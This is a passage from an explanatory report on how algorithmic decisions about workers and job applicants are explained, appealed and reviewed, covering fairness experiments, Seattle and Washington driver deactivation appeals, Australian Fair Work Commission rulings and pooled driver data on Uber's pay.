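Most of these experiments used artificial files or simplified tasks, and they tested models directly rather than the products that employers buy. A product such as Workday's or Eightfold's may add its own instructions, filters and cut-offs. Karvonen and Marks showed that adding just a paragraph about the company brought back a bias that had seemed absent. None of the experiments tested the software that assigns shifts to couriers or trips to drivers.

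The tests also do not show who would have done the job best. A model can rank the same people in the same order every time, with accurate explanations, and still place worse workers above better ones. To check for this, the employer would have to track how the people it hired perform, and it would have no comparable record for those it rejected.

Laboratory results also can't be used to estimate how many real applicants lost an interview because of an error. An employer would need its own logs for that, and would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the cut-off. Applicants are much less able to detect errors, because they usually submit one CV and see one result.

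## Experiments with people on explanations, appeals and human reviewers

An employer can change one line in a CV and run the model again to see whether the line mattered, but this doesn't show whether the applicant would understand the answer or whether a reviewer would notice that the line was wrong. Researchers have therefore run experiments with people who receive automated decisions and people who check them. Most experiments with recipients measure how fair a procedure feels to them rather than how many mistakes it corrects.

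### A loan refusal in 24 versions

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, an invented customer whose loan application it had rejected. The researchers varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether a bank employee checked decisions the software was unsure about, whether and how Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Each participant read one of the 24 resulting versions.

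The explanation gave the weight of each factor and some changes that would have got Kim the loan. In one form of appeal, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would decide again. In the other, a new person would decide from the original file.

Participants rated the bank's information as fairer when Kim got an explanation, and its procedure as fairer when Kim could appeal. The two forms of appeal had about the same effect. The employee's checks made no detectable difference to the procedure's rating, and the results were about seven times as likely if the checks had no effect as if they had one. Participants may have assumed that no employee had looked at Kim's file, since the employee saw only uncertain cases. Checks like these would not help courier D, because a formula that adds up false absences produces no uncertain cases for an employee to check.

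Even with an appeal, participants tended to disagree that Kim had a voice in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result also stayed below −1. The appeal had its largest effect on ratings of whether the decision could be corrected, which is nearly true by definition.

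In a preliminary study, the researchers asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors or their weights, and ten mentioned the use of AI. These are objections to the decision rule, which the Platform Work Directive gives workers little power to change. However, the scenario may have encouraged such answers, because the applicant was invented and had no real record to check for mistakes.

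The participants in the main study were paid volunteers who typically finished in under eight minutes and had nothing at stake. Someone refused a real mortgage would probably care more about whether the appeal worked.

### Dividing snacks by algorithm

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied a real decision with small stakes, in which 71 people in 23 groups divided drinks, crisps and chocolate worth $1 to $5 each and took them home. Each person gave points to the items they wanted, and the website Spliddit calculated a division. Participants rated its fairness three times: after seeing the result, after an explanation, and after a chance to discuss and change the division as a group.

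The explanation described the algorithm's rule and showed everyone's points in a table. It raised some fairness ratings and lowered others. Some people who had missed their first choice learned that everyone had received about the same value. Others thought the division less fair after learning that they had received far less or far more than the rest. Describing the rule did not by itself persuade participants that the result was fair, and one objected to the rule only after seeing the uneven division it had produced.

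An explanation can therefore lower a company's fairness ratings by helping people see what is wrong, so these ratings are a poor measure of the explanation's quality. If D saw the attendance list and found the two false absences, D would presumably give the platform a lower, more accurate fairness rating.

Control over the outcome had a more consistent effect. Once participants could change the division, all the groups considered it fair, although only five groups (22%) changed anything. People could see from the table that a division was uneven, but by trying alternatives they could find out whether a better one existed, and many found that none did. The discussion also brought out reasons that the points had left out, such as one participant wanting an item for her flight.

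Lee and colleagues always ran the three stages in the same order, and no group held a discussion without also having control over the result. The higher ratings may therefore be due as much to the discussion as to the control. The scores also made some people reluctant to speak up. In one group, two people agreed that one should give the other an item, but dropped the idea when a third pointed out how far it would lower the giver's total.

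It is easier to be generous with snacks than with shifts, because six couriers who want three shifts are competing for pay. The closest equivalent on a delivery platform might be to let couriers swap shifts, which helps D only if A, B or C would rather have the evening off.

### When an appeal makes no difference to how people feel

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation decisions in a large online experiment. None of them improved participants' ratings of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control, compared with having no appeal. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision but also to the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency, and reconsidering one post can't settle those broader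 objections.

This seems to contradict the results about Kim's loan. The results may differ because participants in the loan study judged a description of someone else's appeal, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues studied how people experience contesting a decision. People may like the idea of an appeal more than the process of making one.

Appeals also do little to make a bad rule seem legitimate. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine surveys about decisions that companies make with algorithms. Offering an appeal made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate, but most of these gains disappeared when the algorithm used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or a person's race. Notices and impact statements, which are cheaper for a company to provide, generally didn't help even when the algorithm used no such factor.

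The outcome strongly influences these ratings. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect outweighed the effect of being told it was biased. In *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, a survey experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, agreement with the outcome raised perceived legitimacy more consistently than anything else tested. A platform could therefore improve its fairness ratings by granting more appeals, whether or not the workers were right.

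### What job seekers choose

In the best recent experiment on hiring, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. For each pair, participants chose the system they would rather have evaluate them, instead of rating a single system.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
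|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
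| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers in the experiment valued an appeal about equally whether the system made 10% or 30% wrongful rejections, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points. If they valued an appeal only for the mistakes it might correct, they should have valued it much more at 30%, when it could help three times as many qualified applicants.

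Wang and colleagues think applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake. They add that people may doubt an appeal would work at an employer that makes so many mistakes, in which case the two effects could cancel out. Participants learned only that an appeal was available, not how long it took or how often it succeeded, and real appeals take time and effort.

Job seekers may also misjudge which safeguards would protect them. Under AI screening, no human sees the applications that the software rejects, so the person making the final decision cannot help applicants who were wrongly rejected. Yet job seekers preferred AI suggestions to AI screening by only 3 points, and the gap did not grow as errors became more common.

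A chatbot that explains hiring decisions can also impress applicants without correcting anything. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), job seekers rated such a chatbot as significantly fairer than their past experiences of hiring. But they were comparing a helpful conversation with experiences that probably included unexplained rejections. When one participant uploaded a description of one job and then asked about another, the chatbot kept referring to the first.

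### Why people want a human to decide

The employee in Kim's bank study made no difference, but human involvement was among the features job seekers liked most. Wang and colleagues suggest that the findings differ partly because their participants learned who made the decision, whereas the bank's employee only supervised the software.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, found that people rated government decision procedures as fairest when software advised a human who stayed closely involved, and as least fair when software decided alone. They rated procedures where a human usually followed the software about as fair as those where a human decided without it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that who makes a decision affects how fair people feel it is, because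 it changes how they perceive the decision-maker's ability and integrity.

People may also prefer human reviewers because they think they can influence them. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposed this explanation and found that the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. A reviewer open to influence can respond to a good argument, but may also favour workers who write well. If a platform asks every courier for the same things, such as the time of a crash and a screenshot, couriers who are fluent in the platform's language have less of an advantage.

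### What reviewers do with a recommendation

People who check software's recommendations often agree with them, as the CV screeners did when they received racially skewed AI advice. Wang and colleagues cite research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc and by Green on reviewers who defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate. So reviewers can do harm by leaving wrong decisions in place or by overturning correct ones.

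Explanations don't reliably help people make better decisions with AI advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues', explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make the joint decisions less accurate. But a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, listed in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), reports that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI.

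These results may differ because some explanations give a reviewer more to check than others. The explanation "low reliability" makes D's lost shift sound justified, whereas a list of four dates lets a reviewer compare each absence with the app's crash logs.

Daish and colleagues tested a warning about bias instead of a reason for the recommendation. Forty-eight people without special training decided whether to grant parole to successive groups of candidates under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, participants showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. They were slightly fairer than with recommendations only, and performed the task better.

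The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so participants can't have improved by learning about a real fault in the AI. The chart may have worked by reminding them to watch for bias, and that effect could fade for someone who reviews fifty cases a day.

Participants saw each candidate's record but nothing in the candidate's own words. This gap is important for workers, since D's description of the app failure includes the fact missing from the record. A worker's statement might help reviewers find mistakes, or it might make them more lenient. To test this, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same flagged accounts, including some known to be wrongly flagged, and show the workers' statements to only one group. They would then count how many wrong flags and how many correct flags each group overturned.

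### A thousand flags and one reviewer

The number of wrong flags a reviewer overturns and the number of right ones both matter. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and is wrong about 100 of them. A reviewer looks at every case and overturns 30% of the wrong flags (30 drivers) and 5% of the right ones (45 drivers).

| | Wrong flags (100) | Right flags (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overturns the flag | 30 | 45 |
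| Reviewer upholds the flag | 70 | 855 |

The reviewer correctly clears 30 drivers, wrongly clears 45 and leaves 70 wrong flags in place. Most of the 75 reversals are therefore mistakes, even though the reviewer is six times as likely to overturn a wrong flag as a right one. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 115.

The review can still be worthwhile if it clears 45 dishonest drivers along with 30 honest ones, provided that wrongly blocking a driver does more than one and a half times as much harm as wrongly clearing one. That seems plausible when the suspected fraud is an exaggerated fare, and less so when it is a stranger driving on a stolen account.

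The balance also depends on how accurate the software is. If only 20 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, the same reviewer would correctly clear 6 drivers and wrongly clear 49. If instead the software stayed the same, but evidence from drivers helped the reviewer overturn 60% of the wrong flags while overturning correct flags at the same rate as before, 40 wrong flags would stand and total wrong decisions would fall to 85.

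A platform can't judge its reviewers by how often they overturn the software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong. A reviewer who overturned 75 flags at random would correct only seven or eight of those errors. The platform has to find out whether the flags were correct in a sample of cases, including some that the reviewer upheld, and compare the results with the reviewer's decisions.

Suppose the original reviewer sees only the cases that drivers appeal. Of the 100 wrongly flagged drivers, 80 appeal, but only 180 of the 900 others do, because many of them know they would lose. The reviewer would then handle 260 cases, about a quarter of the total, and would correctly clear 24 drivers and wrongly clear 9. That would leave 85 wrong decisions overall. This result depends on wrongly flagged drivers being more likely to appeal, and the 20 who don't appeal would remain flagged.

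### Being heard and having the mistake corrected

A company could gain from offering an appeal that almost never changes a decision, if the offer alone makes people more willing to accept bad results. Martin and Waldman's surveys suggest this is possible, as does the finding that job seekers valued an appeal without knowing whether it worked. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's review of three deactivations little more than symbolic, but a participant who read only a description of the two-person review might well have rated it fair.

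Acceptance can also shift blame away from the company. After Lee and colleagues explained the division of snacks, 12 participants blamed unsatisfactory results on how people had distributed their points, not on the algorithm. A courier who sees their own attendance figures next to a low score might similarly blame themselves, even though the platform decided to count failures of its own app as absences.

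Defenders of such procedures can reply that being heard has value even when the result stays the same, an idea psychologists have long studied as procedural justice. Wang and colleagues cite research by Lind and colleagues in which a chance to speak made decisions seem fairer even when it came too late to change them. They also cite an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the changes allowed were too small to improve the forecast much. On this view, a hearing shows people that the decision-maker takes them seriously, and it is reasonable for them to care about that.

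This is a good reason to let workers speak, but it doesn't justify misleading them about what speaking can achieve. A platform that promises D a review implies that the result could change. If D only gets a polite conversation with someone who can't edit the attendance record, D's score stays at 84 and D doesn't get the evening's pay back. Participants in the loan study also seem to have distinguished having an appeal from having a say, since they rated the procedure as fairer with an appeal but still didn't think Kim had much influence.

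Researchers could test how much people value the hearing itself by telling them different success rates for appeals. Wang and colleagues varied how often the hiring system made mistakes, but not how often an appeal corrected them. If job seekers valued an appeal that reverses 1% of wrongful rejections as much as one that reverses 40%, they would be valuing the hearing for its own sake. The employer would still have to count the other 99% of wrongful rejections as uncorrected mistakes.

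## Records from systems in use: appeal outcomes and audits of workers' data

The job seekers who valued an appeal so highly did not know how often one would succeed, but records of real appeals give some idea. Ride-hailing drivers in Seattle have been able to take Uber and Lyft before an outside party since 2021, and Australian platform workers gained a similar right in 2025. Workers can't individually appeal the way a platform calculates pay. The best evidence on those calculations comes from drivers' own trip records, which researchers and unions have begun to pool.

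### How a driver appeals in Washington State

In 2020 Seattle passed the first US law that let ride-hailing drivers formally challenge a deactivation. The ordinance took effect in July 2021 and covered deactivations until the end of 2022, when a state law, House Bill 2076, replaced it. Uber, Lyft and the local Drivers Union backed the state law, according to Yoon-Hendricks (2023) in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*.

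In Washington State, a company that blocks a driver must send a notice that the driver may have a right to appeal and to have a representative (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*). The representatives come from a centre run by the Drivers Union. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that follow. A union representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's first language, and copies messages, earnings and other evidence from the driver's phone. Once the driver has signed an authorisation, the union's lawyers ask the company why it blocked the account.

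Uber was the first company to agree on detailed rules for driver appeals with Washington state, in a deal affecting about 35,000 drivers, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries announced that Uber would have two weeks to answer requests for information and that both sides would first try to settle cases informally within 30 days. Unresolved cases go to a panel that includes a neutral member both sides accept. The company must show just cause, meaning a fair and sufficient reason for the deactivation. Before these laws, drivers had to prove their innocence. The panel's decisions are binding and can include back pay. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, by comparison, the company can handle the first review entirely internally.

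Some of the most disputed cases never reach the panel, because drivers can't appeal a deactivation that relates to an allegation of assault, harassment, discrimination or deliberate fraud. Uber accused all four drivers in the first Amsterdam lawsuit of fraud, so they probably couldn't have appealed in Washington. An accusation of assault may justify blocking an account at once, but that makes it more important for the driver to get a quick hearing.

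### What the 80% figure measures

Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), at the University of Washington, studied the Seattle scheme in *Deactivation with and without Representation*. They surveyed 134 drivers, held focus groups with 16, and analysed 1,420 cases that the centre handled between July 2021 and January 2023. About 80% of the drivers who got the union's help regained their accounts.

Rao and colleagues shorten this to the claim that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal. The study doesn't show that four in five deactivations were mistakes, because a driver can regain an account without the company having been wrong. Over half of the cases concerned minor issues, such as an expired for-hire licence or a scan sent in place of an original document. A driver who renews the licence and goes back to work counts towards the 80%, although Uber says regulations require it to restrict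 drivers whose documents are not in order.

The figure also leaves out drivers who never went to the centre. Suppose Uber and Lyft deactivate 2,000 drivers, 500 of them wrongly. The centre takes on 400 cases, of which 300 are wrongful deactivations. It gets all 300 of those drivers back online, along with 20 others who have renewed a licence. Its success rate is 80%, although only 25% of all the deactivations were wrong.

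Lyft similarly objected that the study ignored drivers who had asked the company itself for a review. Reported appeal outcomes in New York depend heavily on which drivers are counted. A drivers' group there reported that 90% of its cases ended in reinstatement, while a survey found that 95% of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed were still blocked, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*. Drivers who have their accounts back have less reason to answer such a survey. Both companies disputed the survey, and Uber said that fewer than 2% of its drivers in the city had been permanently deactivated in half a year, Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports.

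The 80% also does not measure how much a representative helps, because some of these drivers would have succeeded alone. But the survey suggests that many would have struggled. English was not the first language of 83% of respondents, according to Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023). The union also reports that 80% said they could reach a helpful person at the centre, and that only 23% of those strongly agreed that they could resolve an unjust deactivation with Uber and Lyft. Strong agreement is a higher bar than being able to reach someone, so the gap probably overstates the difference. A better test was possible in the centre's first six months, when it had a backlog, as Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* describes. Assigning the next free representative by lot would have been a fair way to handle the queue, and it would have let researchers compare drivers who got help early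 with drivers who were still waiting.

Schwartz and colleagues also found that the companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but that drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. They infer that drivers of colour more often lose access over problems that can be resolved. White drivers with simple problems may instead have sorted them out directly with the company more often, leaving the centre with white drivers' harder cases. The two explanations would call for different remedies, and telling them apart would require the companies' own complaint records.

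### Months without an account, and the price of a day

Drivers who got their accounts back had gone a median of 111 days without access. Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for nearly ten years, said that a drunk passenger attacked him in September 2022 while he was photographing vomit in his car. The police soon found that he was not at fault and dropped the case, but Uber kept his account blocked. He got no reply until the centre took up his case the following March, and he regained access only in August, eleven months after the attack. Meanwhile, he drove for Lyft, where he had much less work.

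The Seattle rules require companies to compensate drivers for such delays when the deactivation was unwarranted. For each day of the deactivation, the company owes the driver their average daily earnings over the preceding 12 weeks. If a driver earned $12,600 in those 84 days, the average is $150, so the company owes $4,500 for 30 days without access, plus 12% interest. The 84 days include days off, so the driver does not have to prove which days they would have worked. The state law leaves the companies and the centre to agree on the formula, and the union still uses the 12-week average.

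If the company neither supplies the driver's earnings nor accepts the driver's evidence, a fixed rate of $200 a day applies, which rises with inflation. For the driver who averaged $150, a company that withheld its records would owe $6,000 instead of $4,500. But a driver who averaged $250 is owed $7,500, so the company could save $1,500 by withholding its records and rejecting the driver's evidence. Awarding whichever amount is higher would remove that incentive, provided the driver had some proof of the higher earnings.

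By late 2024 the union had helped more than 1,400 drivers regain access and had recovered about $3.5 million. That is roughly $2,500 for each reactivated driver, or 17 days' pay at $150 a day. Many of these drivers were owed nothing, because the companies had been right to wait for a valid document, and others may have preferred a quick return to work to a long dispute about money. But the median time without access was 111 days, so a lot of lost income was probably never recovered.

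It would be cheaper for everyone to find the mistake before the driver loses any work. A newer Seattle law, which covers some other app-based workers but not ride-hailing drivers, requires an investigation and 14 days' notice before most deactivations. It also gives workers access to the records the company looked at, according to a City of Seattle fact sheet. It makes an exception for egregious misconduct. Since July 2025, companies have also had to send the city records every quarter, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. If these reports include the deactivations that nobody appealed, they could provide the total that the 80% figure lacks. Uber and Instacart asked the federal courts to block the law, and in March 2026 an appeals court refused, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation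 Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

### Calculating lost pay with FareShare

The union's representatives used to photograph 12 weeks of earnings screens on a driver's phone to work out the driver's daily average. Legal staff then typed the figures into a spreadsheet. They could easily confuse one August with the next, and a missing week meant another appointment. Some drivers couldn't open the screens because the company had locked them out of the app.

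Rao and colleagues built FareShare to replace this work. The driver signs in to their Uber or Lyft account through the program, and a data company called Argyle copies the trip records. A lawyer enters the deactivation date, and the program calculates the average, the lost pay and the interest.

Between 31 December 2024 and 31 March 2025, 122 users connected 178 accounts. When everything worked, collecting the earnings took two to three minutes instead of 20 to 25. Producing the report took about two minutes instead of two to three hours. The old times are the staff's own estimates, and the researchers watched only two lawyers make reports. The new times exclude the wait for the records to arrive, which could last up to a day.

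Reliability was a bigger problem. Records for 35 accounts (20%), mostly from Uber, never arrived, and the lawyers stopped using the program for some cases. Representatives also kept taking screenshots. The lawyers wanted several kinds of evidence and did not yet trust the new kind on its own.

Some drivers were frightened when Uber sent them a security warning during sign-up. One email gave the sign-in location as Chicago, although the driver was in Seattle. The drivers' fear was reasonable, since Uber had accused Abdifatah Abdalla of fraud over sign-ins from two distant places.

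The consent process also caused problems. FareShare was a university project, so drivers had to read a research consent form and then press a separate button to share their data with the union. Some found the wording intimidating or unclear, and some missed the button, so the lawyers didn't get their records. The union's organisers wanted sharing to be the default. That is reasonable for earnings, since someone who asks a union to claim lost pay surely expects it to see what they earned. But the files can also contain years of trips with locations. The program could share the 12 weeks of data needed for the claim by default and ask separately about everything else, including use in research.

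The lawyers did find uses for those locations. In one case a company had left out a disputed trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the coordinates in FareShare's records confirmed it. Such checks help drivers even when no pay is at stake, because otherwise the company's log is the only account of what happened.

### What Australia's tribunal has decided

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, can order a platform to restore a worker's account and lost pay. Workers must apply within 21 days. They qualify only if they had worked through the platform regularly for at least six months and earned less than a set limit. A government code sets out how platforms must warn workers, hear their response and decide.

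The most detailed ruling on software so far concerns Umair Ayyub, an Uber Eats courier in Canberra. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* (2026) reports that Uber Eats deactivated him in July 2025 because his satisfaction rating had fallen below 85%. Customers and restaurants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 7.2% of deliveries. In his last 100 rated trips before the formal warning, Ayyub had 20 negative ratings, nine of them unexplained. If his deliveries were also rated 7.2% of the time, those 100 ratings came from about 1,400 deliveries, and roughly 1.4% of his deliveries received a negative rating.

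Uber Eats had introduced the threshold in late 2024 but did not tell Ayyub about it until February 2025. It also required couriers to score 85% across their last ten rated trips, which allows at most one thumbs-down, and never told them it used this method. A courier whom 90% of raters like would fail that test by chance about a quarter of the time. After his final warning, Ayyub's new ratings averaged 85.7%, but the older ones kept his overall score too low.

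Software handled every step up to the preliminary deactivation notice. A review team in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's reply, but could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include his explanations about parking, traffic and apartment buildings. The reviewers were therefore not free to disagree with the software, and experiments suggest that reviewers often defer to software even when they have that freedom. On 10 April 2026, a three-member bench held that the code requires "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". It ordered Uber Eats to reactivate Ayyub and found that he should also receive lost pay.

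Two other couriers had challenged the 85% threshold before the Commission without lawyers, and both times the Commission found it reasonable. Ayyub also lost his first hearing, but he won on appeal with help from the Transport Workers' Union and a barrister, who raised issues that had not come up in the earlier cases. This is only one comparison, and the facts may have differed, but it suggests that a representative can contribute legal arguments as well as documents and translation.

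In an earlier case, Uber deactivated the driver Mohammad Shareef Hotak in April 2025. According to TWU's *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025), passengers had assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car. Uber reactivated him while his case was under way, then argued that the Fair Work Commission could no longer order lost pay. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the Commission's bench ordered it anyway, because otherwise a platform could avoid compensation by reactivating the worker whenever it expected to lose. Motro and Setter, two lawyers who summarise the decision for businesses, call this practice "tactical reinstatement".

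Australian workers can also contest the kinds of allegations that Washington excludes. In *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a driver faced a complaint of sexually inappropriate behaviour. The Fair Work Commission found that serious misconduct had not been established and that Uber had not followed the code. It reached the same conclusion about the code in *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), which also involved complaints of sexual misconduct. A ruling that a platform did not follow the code does not establish that the worker was innocent, and passengers have an interest in a procedure that gets such cases right. But an exclusion like Washington's would have denied both men a hearing.

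The scheme covers deactivations since 26 February 2025, and workers probably made slightly fewer than 400 applications in its first ten months. The Commission appears to number applications in sequence, and a driver's application from 30 December 2025 is number 384. The table shows some of the results.

| Worker or case | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotak (September 2025) | Uber | Reactivation and lost pay |
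| Mansoor (October 2025) | Uber | Reactivation and lost pay |
| Al Hussein (October 2025) | Uber | Reactivation and lost pay |
| Warraich (November 2025) | Uber | Reactivation |
| Bandameeda (December 2025) | Amazon | Reactivation and lost pay |
| Khan (January 2026) | Uber Eats | Reactivation and lost pay |
| Ayyub (April 2026) | Uber Eats | Reactivation and lost pay |
| Driver accused of dangerous driving (May 2026) | Uber | Reactivation |
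| Driver with three complaints about his driving (2026) | Uber | Dismissed, because Uber had followed the code |
| Driver reported for substance abuse (2026) | Uber | Dismissed, because the deactivation was not unfair |
| Amazon Flex courier (2026) | Amazon | Dismissed, because she had not worked regularly for six months |

*Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (Sadler, 2026) reports that, in the May case, Uber told the driver too little about the allegations and did not investigate them properly. Information on the dismissals comes from summaries such as Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026). The table omits the outcomes of hundreds of other applications, so eight wins in eleven cases is not a success rate. Some workers presumably settled or gave up, and platforms sometimes back down. For example, Uber blocked one driver over a failed background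 check in December 2025 and reactivated him after 67 days, before any ruling on whether the deactivation was fair.

### What 258 Uber drivers' records show about pay

No tribunal in these cases examined how Uber calculates pay. Until 2023, a UK driver's pay depended on the time and distance of the trip, and Uber took a fixed share of the passenger's fare, first 20% and later 25%. Uber began introducing dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. Under this system, software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

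*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared drivers' records from before and after the change. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, to request their data from Uber under data protection law. The 258 drivers contributed data on more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their times. They removed names and other direct identifiers before the analysis. The files contained passengers' fares, so the researchers could calculate Uber's share of each trip, except for trips in the year before dynamic pricing, when the fare field apparently held something else. Uber's app does not show drivers these fares, and Uber forbids drivers to ask passengers about them.

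| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only the drive to the passenger and the trip | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Hourly pay of the same 114 drivers, counting waiting time | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per driver for each hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The first two rows are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. The pay figures do not deduct fuel, insurance or repairs. Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work, as a UK employment tribunal held it should, but by only 3% under Uber's definition, so most of the loss came from longer waits rather than lower pay while driving. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. One driver said the reason was that drivers have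 costs and Uber does not.

New drivers joined during the period, so a fall in average pay could partly reflect a change in who was working. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, however, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more of the trips that Uber offered them, but did not clearly differ in hours or experience. The records don't show whether Uber rewards drivers who accept more trips or whether drivers who get better offers have less reason to refuse.

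Uber told the BBC that its share had been stable for years and that very high shares did not persist when averaged over a week. The mean share in the study was still 25%, but Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share is 25%, yet it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%, whereas a fixed 25% share would give it £12.50. This is how Uber could keep 38% more per hour of driving without any rise in its average share. The £11.70 is not profit, because Uber has other costs, and if the researchers did not adjust the hourly amounts for inflation, rising prices explain part of the increase.

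The evidence on predictability is weaker. The researchers trained a model on one year's trips, using distance, time of day and more than 60 other details, and tested how well it predicted pay in later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. The model trained on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay well, scoring 0.84, but the one trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned over the years about good times and places may no longer help them. But a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024. If old patterns had become useless, those models should have failed too. An unstable model may partly explain the −54. By 2024, training on the previous year's data worked again, so drivers could in principle relearn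 the system.

The study has no control group, so it can't establish that dynamic pricing caused the changes. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and drivers in the study complained about a wave of recruitment, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. The 258 volunteers are also a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and people who join a workers' data project may have had more trouble with Uber than most. These problems affect the findings on Uber's share of fares less, because a fixed 25% share could not have produced trips on which Uber kept half the fare.

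### Pooled records in the United States

American drivers have no general right of access to their data like the one in the GDPR, so projects in the US collect records from workers' phones and accounts. Binns and colleagues drew on one such project, Shipt Calculator, in which workers for the delivery company Shipt pooled their pay data. The data showed that a new pay algorithm had raised some workers' pay and lowered others', much as Uber's change did in the UK.

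FareShare grew out of FairFare, which uses drivers' trip records to estimate the share of fares that Uber and Lyft keep. Binns and colleagues credit FairFare with influencing a 2024 Colorado law that requires companies to tell drivers a trip's fare, distance and direction before they accept it. The law applies to drivers across the state, and an appeal panel could not have made such a rule.

*Empty Miles* (2026), a Drivers Union report drawing on more than 950,000 Uber trips in Washington State from 2019 to 2024, found that drivers' average distance without a passenger rose from 3.5 to 9.9 miles per trip. The union campaigns on this issue and its sample may not be typical, but the report also uses county records of all trips and driver permits, which don't depend on volunteers. The rise is consistent with the longer waits in the UK, where Uber introduced dynamic pricing at a different time,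 so both may result from too many drivers for the available passengers.

Each way of collecting data has a drawback. Access requests produce the company's own records, including details that workers never see, but Binns and colleagues warn that workers often need to complain to regulators and get legal help before they receive a proper answer. Signing in through Argyle usually takes less than a day, which suits a driver with an appeal pending, but it works only if the company's systems allow the data through. A platform could spare workers both problems by offering a complete, machine-readable download that stays available after it blocks a worker's account.

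### One driver's mistake and everyone's rule

None of the 93 drivers whose hourly pay fell had an obvious decision to appeal. Uber had applied its pricing system as intended, and drivers could see the pay for each trip before accepting it. The pattern became visible only when many drivers combined their records with the fares that passengers had paid. But pooled trip records would not have helped Anwar Abdella in Seattle, because they would not have shown the fact that mattered in his case, which was that the police had cleared him.

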